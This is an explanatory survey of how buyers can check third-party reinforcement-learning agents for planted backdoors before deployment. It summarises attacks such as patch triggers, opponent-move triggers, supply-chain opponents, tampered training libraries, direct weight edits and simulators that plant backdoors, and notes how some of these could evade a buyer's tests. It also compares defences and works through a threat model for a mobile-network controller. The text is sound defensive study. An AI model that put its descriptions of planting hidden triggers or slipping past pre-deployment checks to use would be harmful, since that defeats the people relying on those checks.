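# Checking a third-party reinforcement-learning agent for backdoors before deployment: what the defender may know and what the check can show

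## Third-party agents, hidden triggers and the check before deployment

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a robot simulator, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have applied the method to games, robots, traffic signals and communication networks.

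Many organisations would rather get a trained agent from a vendor or public repository than train their own. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) lists the work this avoids, which includes long interaction with the environment, designing a suitable reward and searching for good training settings. However, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, notes that organisations which acquire models this way often have little or no view of the training data or the training process.

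Whoever trains an agent can plant a backdoor in it, so that it works in ordinary tests but fails when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. The buyer has to decide whether to deploy the agent without knowing whether it has a backdoor or what the trigger would be.

### Policy, episode and return

In the Atari game Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen knocks a ball into a wall of bricks. At each time step, the agent playing the game receives an observation (here, the latest frames of the screen) and chooses an action, such as moving the paddle left or right. Breaking a brick earns a reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. One run of the game from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward the agent collects in it is the return. If each brick is worth one point and the agent breaks 30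 before the game ends, its return is 30.

Many papers count later rewards for slightly less than earlier ones. They multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1, and the return becomes $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $R(\pi, \mathcal{E})$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathcal{E}$ the environment. Both symbols matter in what follows, because the same policy can score well in one environment and terribly in another. (Most papers on backdoors write "state", or $s$, for what the agent observes.)

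### A policy with two cases

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, a paper from this year's International Conference on Machine Learning, count a policy as backdoored if it behaves like this:

$$
\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{when no trigger is present,} \\ \pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{when one is.} \end{cases}
$$

Here $\pi_{\text{win}}$ is a normal, well-trained policy and $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ is one that makes the agent lose. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) used the same definition four years earlier. The definition describes the agent's behaviour but doesn't specify how the attacker produced it. A single neural network may have learned both policies, or the attacker may have created a hard-coded backdoor by joining a separate failing policy to a normal one with an if-statement.

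The word "trigger" covers two rather different things, and each of them has a standard attack behind it.

In the older attack, *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) trained agents for six Atari games and used a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the upper left corner of the screen as the trigger. In the targeted version, they picked one action in advance and, when the patch was present during training, gave that action a reward of +1 and every other action −1. Stamping the patch on 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough for the finished agents to take the chosen action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, a backdoored agent lost a life after 24 patched states on average, compared with 723 for an ordinary agent under the same patch. The ball needs about 20 states to travel from the paddle to the bricks and back, so the backdoored agent was more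 or less missing the next ball. Without the patch, the backdoored agent lasted 660 states and the ordinary agent 613, a small difference compared with the spread between runs.

To put a patch on the screen, an attacker must be able to edit what the agent receives. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, pointed out that this is often unrealistic, because an attacker can drive a car into view of another car's camera but cannot make a landmark disappear from the picture. Their attacker is another player, and the trigger is a sequence of that player's moves. They used four two-player contests in the physics simulator MuJoCo, between humanoid bodies or four-legged "ants". First they trained a policy to lose quickly, by reversing the sign of the game's reward and penalizing every step that the agent stayed in play. They joined this policy to a normal one with an if-statement and recorded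 games against an opponent that sometimes performed the trigger. Then they trained one network to imitate the recordings. The network needed memory, because the opponent's trigger moves may be over well before the agent has finished losing. Wang and colleagues did not consider the if-statement version a usable attack, because they thought a customer who examined the program would notice the extra branch.

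The trigger itself was very plain: the opponent stood still for a while. The table gives the share of games that the agent won.

| Contest | Backdoored agent, trigger shown | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 9.9% | 47.1% | 47.4% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 17.0% | 49.9% | 49.5% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 10.9% | 28.1% | 35.5% |

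These effects are real but less clear-cut than the Atari ones. In the humanoid race, 69.3% of the triggered games ended in a tie, and the agent lost less often with the trigger than without it (20.8% against 52.2%), so "failing" there mostly means tying. Without the trigger, the sumo agent's win rate was about seven percentage points lower than an ordinary agent's, and a buyer who had an ordinary agent for comparison might have noticed the difference.

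An observation trigger appears in what the agent sees, while an opponent-action trigger consists of another agent's moves. Guo and Huang call the corresponding attacks perturbation-based and adversary-agent. The distinction depends partly on how the trigger is described, since Chen and colleagues treat a patch as a trigger sequence of length one. Both attacks are old for the field and remain the main test cases for defences in 2026, although attackers' methods have since advanced. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) put printed patches on the floor in front of a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The fixed pattern from TrojDRL, a 2019 attack, set off the planted behaviour in only 34.5% of trials. The robot also steers by a laser range finder, which the attacker cannot control, so the same patch appears with different laser readings each time.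 Their own method, which trains the backdoor on a family of patches, worked in 83.5% of trials. TrojDRL's poor results on physical hardware are therefore no reason to think a physical robot is safe from backdoors.

### Two meanings of "poisoned"

Papers in this field use the word "poisoned" for both training data and deployment environments. Poisoned training data are the examples that an attacker tampered with while the agent was learning, such as the 20,000 stamped states in the Atari experiments. A poisoned environment is one in which the attacker may present the trigger. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "poisoning" only for attacks at the training stage. It also notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data, since the attacker must first plant the association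 and later show the trigger.

Kiourti and colleagues use both senses, and others use the second more broadly. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021), for example, calls an environment poisoned whenever the trigger is active, including during training, where the agent learns in eight clean copies of a game and two with the trigger. An in-distribution trigger is one that could occur naturally in the agent's normal environment. The difference between the two senses matters to a buyer, who can't access the training data by the time the agent arrives but can still choose where to run it.

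An agent's score can change greatly with the environment in which it is tested. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) includes an agent for the game Boxing with an average return of 52.22 over 100 games in clean environments and −62.69 in poisoned ones.

### Backdoors and ordinary weaknesses

A bad score in the presence of some odd pattern does not by itself prove that anybody planted anything. Kiourti and colleagues set out what a backdoor requires in terms of expected return. Write $\pi^*$ for an ordinarily trained agent, $\tilde\pi$ for the backdoored one, $\mathcal{E}$ for the clean environment and $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$ for the poisoned one. The attacker wants the backdoored agent to pass for an ordinary one in the clean environment,

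$$|R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\tilde\pi, \mathcal{E})| < \epsilon_1,$$

and wants to make the loss $R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\tilde\pi, \tilde{\mathcal{E}})$ as large as possible once the trigger is there. They add a condition on the ordinary agent:

$$|R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\pi^*, \tilde{\mathcal{E}})| < \epsilon_2.$$

The trigger should do little or no harm to an ordinary agent. The Breakout patch meets this condition because the ordinary agent lasted at least as long with the patch as without it.

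Many inputs do not meet it. Small, carefully chosen changes to an input, known as adversarial examples, often make a neural network go wrong even when nobody interfered with its training. Opponents can exploit similar weaknesses. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues trained players to beat one fixed agent, and Wang and colleagues adapted that technique to build their losing policy. Models also learn bad shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues call the resulting vulnerabilities "natural Trojans" because an attacker may be able to use them just like planted ones. False alarms were a major problem throughout their programme, and often the detector had found only the errors of a badly trained model.

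A buyer can rarely check the condition on the ordinary agent, because that requires a second agent trained for the same task by someone trustworthy. This matters less for deciding whether to deploy than for accusing the supplier or choosing a repair. An agent whose performance collapses when it sees a small patch is unfit for any place where an attacker can put up such a patch, whoever is to blame.

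### What the defender has to work with

Guo and Huang describe the defender's position in a way that fits much of the recent work. The attacker may use any trigger and manipulate any training episode. The defender receives a finished agent and cannot read its parameters or see the attacker's training. The defender must verify the agent in a clean environment, where no attacker presents a trigger, before deploying it in one that is "potentially poisoned".

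Guo and colleagues made much the same assumption in 2022. Their defender could run the agent and record observations, transitions and rewards, but could not access the training procedure. That defender wanted to find out whether the agent had a backdoor at all, whereas the defender in *PolicyGuard* checks at each step during deployment whether the incoming observation is triggering one. Other papers assume different access. Chen and colleagues, for example, give their defender a simulator but no clean data.

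Small changes in these assumptions can determine which attacks are possible. Wang and colleagues rejected a backdoor hard-coded as an if-statement because they assumed the customer could examine the program. Guo and Huang's defender sees only the agent's behaviour, so the hard-coded backdoor becomes a practical threat again. The assumption of a clean environment is also awkward. Under the two-case rule, a test without the trigger runs only $\pi_{\text{win}}$, so the defender may collect thousands of good episodes without ever running the policy that the trigger activates.

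### What a wrong decision costs

If the buyer accepts a backdoored agent, the attacker can choose when to make it fail. In one of the TurtleBot3 demonstrations by Huang and colleagues, the robot met the printed patch, drove straight on and crashed. Wang and colleagues had self-driving cars and automated trading in mind.

Rejecting a clean agent is a less visible mistake, but it also does harm. Reese and colleagues found that throwing away a valuable model that took a lot of resources to build was often impractical, and in its later years their programme turned towards repairing suspect models. Repair also takes away some of the model's normal performance, with no benefit if the model was clean.

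How often each mistake occurs depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody seems to know. About half of the 19,264 models that the TrojAI programme built for its tests had one, presumably a far higher share than among agents from real suppliers. Suppose one in a hundred agents had a backdoor, and a check caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of sound agents. Out of 1,000 agents, it would catch nine of the ten backdoored ones and wrongly flag 99 sound ones, or eleven for every backdoor found.

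## Writing down what the attacker can do and what the defender may see

A threat model describes what the attacker can do and what the defender knows, can do and wants to prevent. Published defences rely on quite different threat models, so a buyer who picks one by its detection score may later find that it needs something the supplier won't hand over. It helps to start with the attacker, because how a backdoor got in affects which records and parts of the agent are worth asking for.

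### Where a backdoor can get in

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) traces how developers build an agent. They download code or a pretrained model, add libraries and configuration files, train the network, save the weights to a file and test the result in a simulator or in production. An attacker can interfere at several of these stages, possibly without the supplier's knowledge.

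Most published attacks tamper with the training run itself, as TrojDRL does by stamping screens and altering rewards. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea later published two more, SleeperNets (2024) and Q-Incept (2025). In the classification by Vyas and colleagues, SleeperNets alters the states and rewards from which the agent learns, and Q-Incept alters its actions too. Both leave the defender with much the same problem, an ordinary-looking network that has learned to respond to an observation trigger. A dishonest supplier already has the access these attacks require. Vyas and colleagues consider them impractical because the attacker has to get into a secure training system, but that objection is fair only if the attacker is an outsider.

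An honest supplier can also end up with a backdoored agent. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) studies developers who download a ready-made player for their own agent to train with. The Supply-Chain Backdoor attack (SCAB) is built into that player, which makes only legal moves. The player usually tries to win, but occasionally it performs the trigger, doing nothing for four time steps, and checks how the learning agent responds. If the agent happens to make the moves the attacker wants (in Pong, four steps downwards), the player loses on purpose until the agent has received a set amount of reward. Training then reinforces that response to the trigger.

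The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Fox in the Henhouse* gives a peak success rate above 90% with 3% of the training data corrupted. But across three Atari games, two learning algorithms and two kinds of network, Liu and colleagues found that the trigger worked between 31.4% and 91.3% of the time. Networks with memory were more vulnerable than networks without it in every pairing. The 91.3% came from Boxing, where the agent's average return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30% of its time steps on the trigger, but only to 75.1 when it spent 5%.

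Even without the trigger, the attack sometimes showed in an agent's score. One attacked Pong agent averaged 15.3 against an ordinary opponent, while an agent trained without the attack averaged 18.9. A developer who inspected the downloaded player might also become suspicious, because it has to keep track of its reward and switch between behaviours, which takes more than a plain neural network. The eventual buyer never sees that player, so a supplier's good reputation is weaker evidence than it seems. The trigger may also be a sequence of moves that only another player in the environment can make.

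Vyas and colleagues put their first attack, TrojanentRL, in the rollout buffer, the training software that holds the agent's recent experience until the learning algorithm uses it. Developers usually take this component from a public library and don't read it. The tampered version checks for a white pixel trigger in the corner of the image and, if it finds one, changes the observations and rewards that the agent learns from. Triggered agents took the attacker's chosen action 23% of the time in Space Invaders and 100% in Beam Rider.

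Vyas and colleagues claim that TrojanentRL survives every defence based on retraining, because retraining the agent with the same library plants the backdoor again. They assume that the defender uses that library and don't test the claim (the defence experiments in the paper concern their second attack). The argument seems sound under that assumption, and it means that a buyer who plans to retrain a suspect agent should get the training software from somewhere else.

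Their second attack, InfrectroRL, starts from a clean, finished agent and edits its weights. It needs no training data and takes minutes on a graphics processor. The attacker picks one neuron in the first layer and sets to zero every weight that connects it to pixels outside the trigger patch. Next, the attacker chooses the trigger's pixel values $\Delta_n$ to make the neuron's output as large as possible, and adjusts the neuron so that its input is a small positive number $\lambda$ when the trigger is present. For any other observation, with pixel values $s_n$ in the patch and weights $w_n$, the neuron switches on only if

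$$\sum_n |w_n (s_n - \Delta_n)| < \lambda.$$

With large weights and a small $\lambda$, the pixels have to match the trigger almost exactly. Further edits amplify the signal from layer to layer until it forces the attacker's chosen action. In six Atari games, the edited agents took that action at least 99% of the time when the trigger appeared.

Two defences that try to repair a backdoored network, SHINE and BIRD, worked against TrojDRL but failed on the edited agent. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the TrojDRL agent averaged 20.9 after SHINE and 20.0 after BIRD, while the edited agent averaged −20.4 and −19.9. Training records would not help in such a case, because nothing went wrong during training. If somebody edited the file on its way from the supplier to the buyer, the buyer could detect the change by comparing the file with the supplier's original, even without being able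 to read the weights. This comparison would not reveal an edit made by the supplier.

A hard-coded backdoor needs no learning. Its if-statement can test for one exact pattern, so inputs that only resemble the trigger may have no effect. Of the defences Guo and Huang tested against this kind of backdoor, only SHINE and their own did better than chance.

If the backdoor is a branch in the program around the network, the weights would not expose it, and the buyer would have to read the source code to find it. A sealed program could also react to something outside the agent's observation, such as the date, which no test of patches or opponents would reveal. So a threat model for a sealed program should list everything the program can read.

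Lastly, an attacker can insert a backdoor after delivery. *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Vyas, 2025), describes an attack called InfRLhammer on an agent trained under benign conditions. The attack changes the agent's weights while it is running by using Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of computer memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. No earlier check can find this backdoor, however much access the defender has to the agent, because the backdoor doesn't exist yet. Vyas lists the step from simulation to reality as future work, so the attack may be hard to carry out in practice, but a threat model should still explicitly exclude it or make it the responsibility of whoever protects the hardware.

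### What the attacker can do once the agent is running

In their comparison of earlier attacks, Liu and colleagues separate the access needed to plant a backdoor from the access needed to trigger it. TrojDRL's attacker must tamper with what the agent observes both during training and at deployment. The attacker in BACKDOORL, the opponent-action attack by Wang and colleagues, needs full control of training but at deployment only has to make moves as another player. SCAB's attacker only makes such moves at both stages.

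The deployment half is often easier for the defender to specify. An organisation that protects the connection between a camera and an agent can reasonably rule out an attacker who edits pixels in transit, but not one who puts a printed patch on the floor, like those that steered the TurtleBot3. If other players, vehicles or devices share the environment, the threat model should state how many the attacker may control and what those can do.

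It should also set a limit on the trigger's length. Guo and Huang tested opponent triggers of 5 to 20 steps, and Liu and colleagues used four and eight. Chen and colleagues searched sequences of 60 steps in the ant contest and 10 in the humanoid one. They report that the exact search depth made little difference on their test agents, but this is weaker evidence about an attacker who knows the depth and picks a longer trigger. Guo and Huang allow any trigger, which is a cautious assumption for judging a defence, but a buyer can't test every possible trigger and has to write down some limit so that the test can finish.

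### What the defender can see and do

The NIST taxonomy uses white-box, grey-box and black-box for how much an attacker knows about the model, and it separately classifies attackers by what they can control, such as the training data, the model or the source code. Papers on these defences usually describe the defender's access as "black-box" too, which generally means only that the defender cannot access the weights or the training data. Two "black-box" defences can still need very different kinds of access, so it is better to list what each one needs item by item.

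A defender who has the weights can train the agent further, remove suspicious neurons, and record the network's internal activations while it runs. Many training algorithms also produce a second network, the value network, which predicts the return from the current state. The defender could use it to find situations in which the predicted return suddenly drops. The agent can act without the value network, so a supplier may well leave it out, and Guo and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't get it. A defender who has the training data could look for tampered examples, which would help with TrojDRL's stamped screens but much less with SCAB, where every recorded move is legal.

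The agent's output can also be more or less informative. In a game with a handful of possible moves, the network typically computes a probability for each and then picks one. If an odd patch lowers the probability of the usual move from 95% to 60%, a defender who sees the probabilities will notice, but one with actions-only access may see no change. Guo and Huang point out that two defences borrowed from image classification need the probabilities, namely Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, and STRIP, which tries to recognise inputs that contain a trigger. Their method, PolicyGuard, uses only observations and actions.

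Timing also matters, because SHINE needs the complete episode before it can identify the suspicious steps. That is enough for an investigation, but too late to stop a robot from crashing. PolicyGuard avoids this delay by checking each step.

PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse both search for inputs that make the agent do badly, normally using its reward to measure progress. If the supplier keeps the reward function secret, the defender has to write a failure rule instead. For the humanoid contests, Chen and colleagues counted a fall as a failure. The defender has to specify the failure in advance, and the search will miss any harm that the rule doesn't cover.

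With a simulator that can be reset, the defender can try one continuation, return to the same moment and try another. Plan2Cleanse depends on this. In the humanoid contest it runs about 2,000 simulated steps to choose a single replacement action, and nobody can return a real robot to an earlier state that often. The defender must also be able to trust the simulator, which is doubtful if it comes from the same supplier as the agent.

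To find an opponent-action trigger, the defender must control the opponent. PolicyCleanse does this by taking the opponent's place. An environment with fixed built-in opponents may be enough to find observation triggers, but it doesn't let the defender try out sequences of opponent moves.

To protect the system at run time, the defender must be able to change what the agent observes or does, as well as watch it. Provable Defense has to run between the sensors and the agent, because it moves each observation into a "safe" set before the agent acts on it. Plan2Cleanse replaces the agent's action. PolicyGuard flags a step, but someone still has to decide what the system should do instead, which could be difficult if the agent is steering a car.

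Finally, some defenders have a collection of agents already labelled as clean or backdoored, and can train a classifier on it, as universal Trojan signatures (UTS) does. The TrojAI programme built such collections for research, but someone buying a traffic-signal controller is unlikely to find one for that kind of agent. Vyas and colleagues think the amount of training required is enough to make the method impractical.

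### What the published defences require

Chen and colleagues compare nine defences by whether they need the agent's parameters (its weights) and clean data. Two of the nine, NAS and REStore, haven't come up yet. NAS looks for unusual patterns in the network's activations, and REStore comes from work on ordinary classifiers. The second and third columns below give Chen and colleagues' entries, and the fourth adds requirements that their yes-or-no columns leave out. PolicyGuard isn't among the nine, so its row follows Guo and Huang.

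| Defence | Needs weights? | Needs clean data? | Further requirements | Triggers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | Yes | Action probabilities, according to Guo and Huang | Observation |
| Provable Defense | No | Yes | Power to alter observations | Observation |
| BIRD | Yes | Yes | Value network, according to Guo and Huang | Both |
| SHINE | Yes | No | Complete episodes | Both |
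| PolicyCleanse | Yes | No | Rewards, control of the opponent | Opponent-action |
| UTS | Yes | Yes | Labelled clean and backdoored agents | Observation |
| NAS | Yes | Yes | Internal activations | Observation |
| REStore | No | No | Not designed for reinforcement learning | Observation |
| Plan2Cleanse | No | No | Resettable simulator, rewards or a failure rule, power to override actions | Both |
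| PolicyGuard | No | Yes | Final rewards of the clean episodes | Both |

Some of these entries conflict with what other papers report. Guo and colleagues state that PolicyCleanse doesn't need the parameters of the agent under test, yet Chen and colleagues mark them as required. Both are partly right, because PolicyCleanse finds triggers by playing against the agent, which doesn't require its parameters, and then repairs the agent by training it further, which does. The buyer of a sealed agent can therefore use the search but not the repair. SHINE seems similar, since Guo and Huang ran its detection using only observations and actions.

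The entry for Neural Cleanse is less clear. Chen and colleagues list it as needing weights in their table, but group it with black-box methods in their survey. Guo and Huang require action probabilities, an intermediate level of access. For hard-coded backdoors, they replaced Neural Cleanse with a black-box method called B3D. A buyer who reads only that Neural Cleanse "works on black-box agents" should ask which version the writer means.

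The papers also disagree about which defenses need clean data. Guo and Huang cite BIRD, PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse, among others, as precedent for their clean test environment. But Chen and colleagues mark PolicyCleanse and their own Plan2Cleanse as needing no clean data, and they describe a defender who observes the agent in a "potentially poisoned" environment.

Most of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish clean data from a clean environment. Clean data are recordings that the defender already has and trusts, while a clean environment is a place where the defender can make new ones. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse need no recordings from the supplier. But when they search before deployment, the defender plays the attacker's part. With no real attacker present, the defender can generate as many clean episodes as it wants. Plan2Cleanse does this in the ant contest, where it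 compares a suspected trigger with the results of 500 random action sequences. So even when a method needs no clean data from the supplier, the defender still needs a simulator it can trust.

A "yes" for clean data can also mean very different amounts of work. Chen and colleagues say that Provable Defense needs 12,000 clean steps for an Atari game. Guo and Huang collected 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each to prepare PolicyGuard, or up to four million steps in total. Collecting that many is easy in an Atari emulator, but a physical robot that takes ten steps a second would have to drive for four or five days without a break, and somebody would have to make sure the whole time that no trigger was present.

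### An example: a control program for a mobile network

Open radio access networks (O-RAN) let mobile operators combine parts from different vendors. These parts include xApps, programs that control the network in near real time, for instance by dividing radio capacity between users. Some xApps use reinforcement learning.

Suppose an operator receives such a program from a vendor. The attacker and defender in the statement below come from Chen and colleagues' simulated network, in which one malicious phone sends crafted signal measurements to a backdoored controller. The remaining limits are illustrative, and a real operator would choose its own.

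> The vendor has supplied a sealed program that assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power. It may read only the measurements that phones report. The operator blocks all other inputs, including the date, and checks that the delivered file matches the vendor's original. Somebody may have planted a backdoor, with or without the vendor's knowledge, by interfering with the program's training, editing its weights or adding a hard-coded branch. After deployment, the attacker controls one phone, which can repeatedly report any measurements for up to ten time steps in a row. The attacker can't change other phones' measurements or get into the operator's servers. The operator wants to prevent an innocent phone from losing a stable connection, and to prevent a cell's total data rate from falling by more than 10% because of one phone's behaviour. The operator sees the program's decisions,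 but not the probabilities behind them, the weights, the value network or the training data. It has its own network simulator, which it can return to any earlier moment, and it controls every simulated phone. In the live network, it can replace a decision before it takes effect. This statement doesn't cover groups of phones acting together, other xApps that tamper with shared measurements, triggers longer than ten steps, or memory faults after installation.

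The ten-step limit and the rule about lost connections come from Chen and colleagues, who searched ten steps deep in their simulated network. The second rule is there because a backdoor could slow down a whole cell without disconnecting anyone.

At least one of the exclusions is questionable. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which malicious xApps used their access to shared network data to mislead legitimate ones. An operator that runs programs from many vendors should probably include this case. The attacker could then change the data the controller receives about any phone, so a search that controls only one simulated phone would no longer cover the threat.

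Under the statement as written, the operator can use Plan2Cleanse, the search half of PolicyCleanse and, if it can record enough clean episodes, PolicyGuard. It could also use Provable Defense if it may alter the program's inputs, but that method targets patches in images. It can't use BIRD or the methods that read activations unless the vendor provides more access. Chen and colleagues tried both Plan2Cleanse and PolicyCleanse on a simulated mobile network, but Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard only on games, so its performance on phone measurements is unknown.

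The operator should also check whether it can replace a decision in time. On a desktop computer, Plan2Cleanse took an average of 26.1 milliseconds to work out a replacement in the simulated network, with a spread of 6.9 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues call this well within the 10 milliseconds to one second that a near-real-time control loop allows. That is true for most of the range, but a controller that decides every 10 or 20 milliseconds would usually have acted before the replacement was ready.

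## Setting up a clean test environment

The mobile operator relies on its own network simulator for everything it does before deployment. Other buyers also need an environment where they can search for triggers and record how the agent normally behaves. The results can be misleading if the trigger already occurs in that environment or if its conditions are very different from those in deployment.

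### What "clean" has to mean

Guo and Huang give their defender a clean environment, but a real buyer has to build one and make sure that no trigger occurs in it. Even if the buyer keeps attackers out, some triggers can arise by chance and others may come built into the simulator.

The environment's dynamics, or how it responds to the agent's actions, also have to be close to those of deployment. How close depends on the method. A search for triggers needs a simulator in which a harmful action has harmful results. A monitor trained on clean runs also needs the images, sensor noise and timing to match. Even with a careful copy, any consistent difference between test and deployment could itself serve as the trigger.

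Finally, the defender has to control how each episode starts and what any other agents do. Otherwise it can't repeat a suspicious episode or set up a rare situation. If the other agents come from the supplier, one of them may perform the trigger, as the downloaded agent does in the SCAB attack.

### Simulators, digital twins, test cells and recordings

An ordinary simulator models a type of environment, such as a road or a radio network. It takes few resources to run, the defender can reset it exactly, and it can produce millions of steps without damaging anything. For an agent that plays a video game, the emulator is almost identical to the real environment, but a robot's simulator is only an approximation, and someone other than the defender probably wrote it.

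A digital twin is a simulator that copies one particular installation. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built one for a small 3D-printed robot arm, starting from a scan of the room. Hickok reconstructed about 60 household objects from photographs, tuned their simulated appearance and physical properties to match the originals, and aligned the joint angles of the real and simulated arms so that the same policy could run on both. This work makes sense if the buyer knows exactly where the agent will operate, but much less sense if the agent will work in hundreds of different buildings.

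In a physical test cell, the real machine runs in a closed space where the defender controls what the sensors can see. The test has real physics and sensor noise, and the defender doesn't have to trust a simulator's developer. But testing this way is slow, and Hickok notes that studies on real robots can typically manage only tens of runs per condition. Hickok also notes that one test facility reported a misaligned camera and objects that wore out during the evaluation. It is also hard to reset the scene exactly. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a workaround in which software overlays the simulated starting scene on the live camera picture and a person moves the real objects until the two match.

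The defender may also have recordings from real operation, which are easy to obtain and contain genuine sensor readings. However, a recording doesn't change in response to the agent's actions. If the agent turns left where the recorded vehicle went straight on, the next frame doesn't show the result of that turn. Recordings are therefore useful for checking single decisions or fitting a filter, but they can't show what return the agent would have earned. They are also clean only if no attacker was active during recording, which a mobile operator can hardly guarantee for traffic from a live network.

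Combining these can work better than using any one alone. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares driving systems in pure software, with a real vehicle connected to a simulator, in mixed reality and on the road. Mixed reality, where the system perceives the real world but the obstacles are simulated, matched real outcomes most consistently. It also lets a buyer worried about triggers control the obstacles.

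### What to record, and how much

For each run, the buyer should save the simulator's version and settings, the starting state, every observation exactly as the agent received it, every action, the rewards, and the other agents' moves. A monitor won't need all of this, but the full record helps explain failures. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that two policies with the same success rate may differ a lot in robustness, and that some kinds of failure are far more serious than others.

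More data make averages steadier and give a monitor more examples of normal behaviour. Guo and Huang show that PolicyGuard's uncertainty about an ordinary step shrinks towards zero as the number of clean episodes grows, assuming that the step comes from the same distribution as the clean data. Another million steps in an empty warehouse would therefore do little to help a monitor judge a robot's behaviour around forklifts after deployment.

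Hickok's benchmark is a good example of planned coverage. It has 916 episodes covering 15 combinations of task and object type, and about half use a changed background or robot colour. The best policies trained on Hickok's data scored about 61% overall, but none of the trained policies exceeded 17% on the 48 episodes in which the arm had to rotate an object to fit it into a tight space. A buyer who tested only typical scenes would have missed this weakness, and a backdoor that affects only tight spaces would be just as easy to miss.

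### When the simulator itself is untrusted

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the developer of a simulator can plant a backdoor in agents that other people train on it. Many robot simulators only receive actions and return the next state, while the user's own code computes the reward. The developer therefore can't reward the agent for misbehaving, as TrojDRL does, and may not know the task. The paper's attack, Daze, instead leaves the agent worse off if it ignores the trigger.

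Daze exploits the fact that random actions are a bad strategy in almost any task worth training for. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The best available action is always at least as good as a random one,

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \ge \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \text{random}}\,[Q(s,a')],$$

and usually much better. At a small random fraction of steps, the tampered simulator adds the trigger to the observation it returns. If the agent responds with the attacker's target action, the simulator discards the command and returns the same state without the trigger, so the agent loses nothing. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. In the Atari games there were eight such steps, and in the robot tasks the number grew with the distance between the agent's action and the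 target. The simulator also marks the observations during this "dazed" period, for instance with noise, so that the agent can learn to associate them with poor returns.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in tasks where acting at random is never optimal, a policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator always obeys the trigger. They also prove that the same policy is optimal in the untampered simulator, so the attack need not reduce normal performance.

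In three standard simulated robot tasks, backdoored agents took the target action (to within 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1) between 92.4% and 98.5% of the time when the trigger was present. The trigger was an extra number attached to the observation, which is easier to learn than an object in a picture. Two further tasks used depth-camera images with a plus-shaped object as the trigger. In one, a small wheeled robot had to cross an intersection after another robot had passed, and in the other, a robot had to carry a ball on a plate. The attack worked 92.3% and 93.2% of the time. Without the trigger, the intersection agent's average return was 226.7, compared with 238.4 for an ordinary agent. In all five tasks, the trigger appeared in 1% of training steps, and the agent was dazed in another 0.2% to 2.3%.

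Rathbun and colleagues measured all these rates in simulation, then ran the two camera-based agents on real robots with a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. In their videos, one robot drives into the other, and the second robot spins into a wall. Recordings of two runs in each task show a clear change in speed or steering. These results show that such a backdoor can survive the move to hardware, but not how often it does.

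Suppose the buyer tests the finished agent in the same simulator. Rathbun and colleagues didn't run this test, but their algorithm suggests what would happen if the tampering were still active. An intersection episode that lasts the full 1,000 steps would contain about ten triggers. Each time, the agent would choose full speed ahead and the simulator would discard that action, so there would be no crash and the score would stay high. The buyer would then record these steps as clean data.

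Comparing the agent with a trustworthy one would make matters worse, because the backdoored agent could perform better. The trustworthy agent hasn't been trained to respond to the trigger, so it would usually choose some other action and then move at random for the next few steps. With the settings used for Atari, this would affect a little over 2% of its steps.

The records might still reveal the tampering, since they would show a robot that stayed where it was after receiving a command to accelerate. But Rathbun and colleagues point out that developers often vary images and actions at random during training to prepare an agent for the real world, and that an attacker can hide the trigger and the dazed steps among these variations. If the buyer switches off the variations to make tests repeatable, this may also switch off the tampering, and the trigger would then never appear in the test.

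If a buyer searches for triggers in this simulator by placing a plus-shaped object in the scene, the object should still cause a visible crash, because the simulator in the published algorithm discards harmful commands only after triggers that it inserted itself. A more careful attacker could make the simulator detect the buyer's object too and discard the harmful commands that follow it.

### When the trigger is part of normal experience

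An untampered simulator can also produce the trigger. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) trained clean and backdoored agents in four simple environments to study in-distribution triggers, which can occur naturally in the environment. Three of the environments have such a trigger. The trigger in the fourth, plain LavaWorld, changes the numbers in the observation in a way that never happens naturally.

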